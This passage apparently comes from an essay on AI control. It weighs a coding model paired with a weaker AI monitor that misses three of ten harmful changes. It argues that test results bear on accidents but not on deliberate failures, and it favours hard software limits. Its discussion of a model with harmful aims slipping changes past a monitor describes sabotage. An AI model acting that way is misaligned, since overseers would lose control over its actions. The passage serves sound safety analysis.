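The two views are closer than they look, because a demonstrably reliable AI checker would itself be a safe AI. Bloomfield and Rushby's condition is also a problem for the pair in the example. The coding model completes 999 out of 1,000 tasks without harm, while the monitor misses three out of ten harmful changes. The comparison is a little unfair because the monitor faces only the hard cases, but the monitor is still not demonstrably more reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument therefore supports hard limits in ordinary software much better than it supports a weak AI monitor.

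It seems reasonable to count the coding model's measured behaviour as evidence about accidents, as long as the company tests the pair together and repeats the tests after each update. The same measurements are very weak evidence about deliberate failures. For those, the company would need separate evidence that the model has no harmful aims, or limits that keep the damage tolerable even if every harmful change gets past the monitor.
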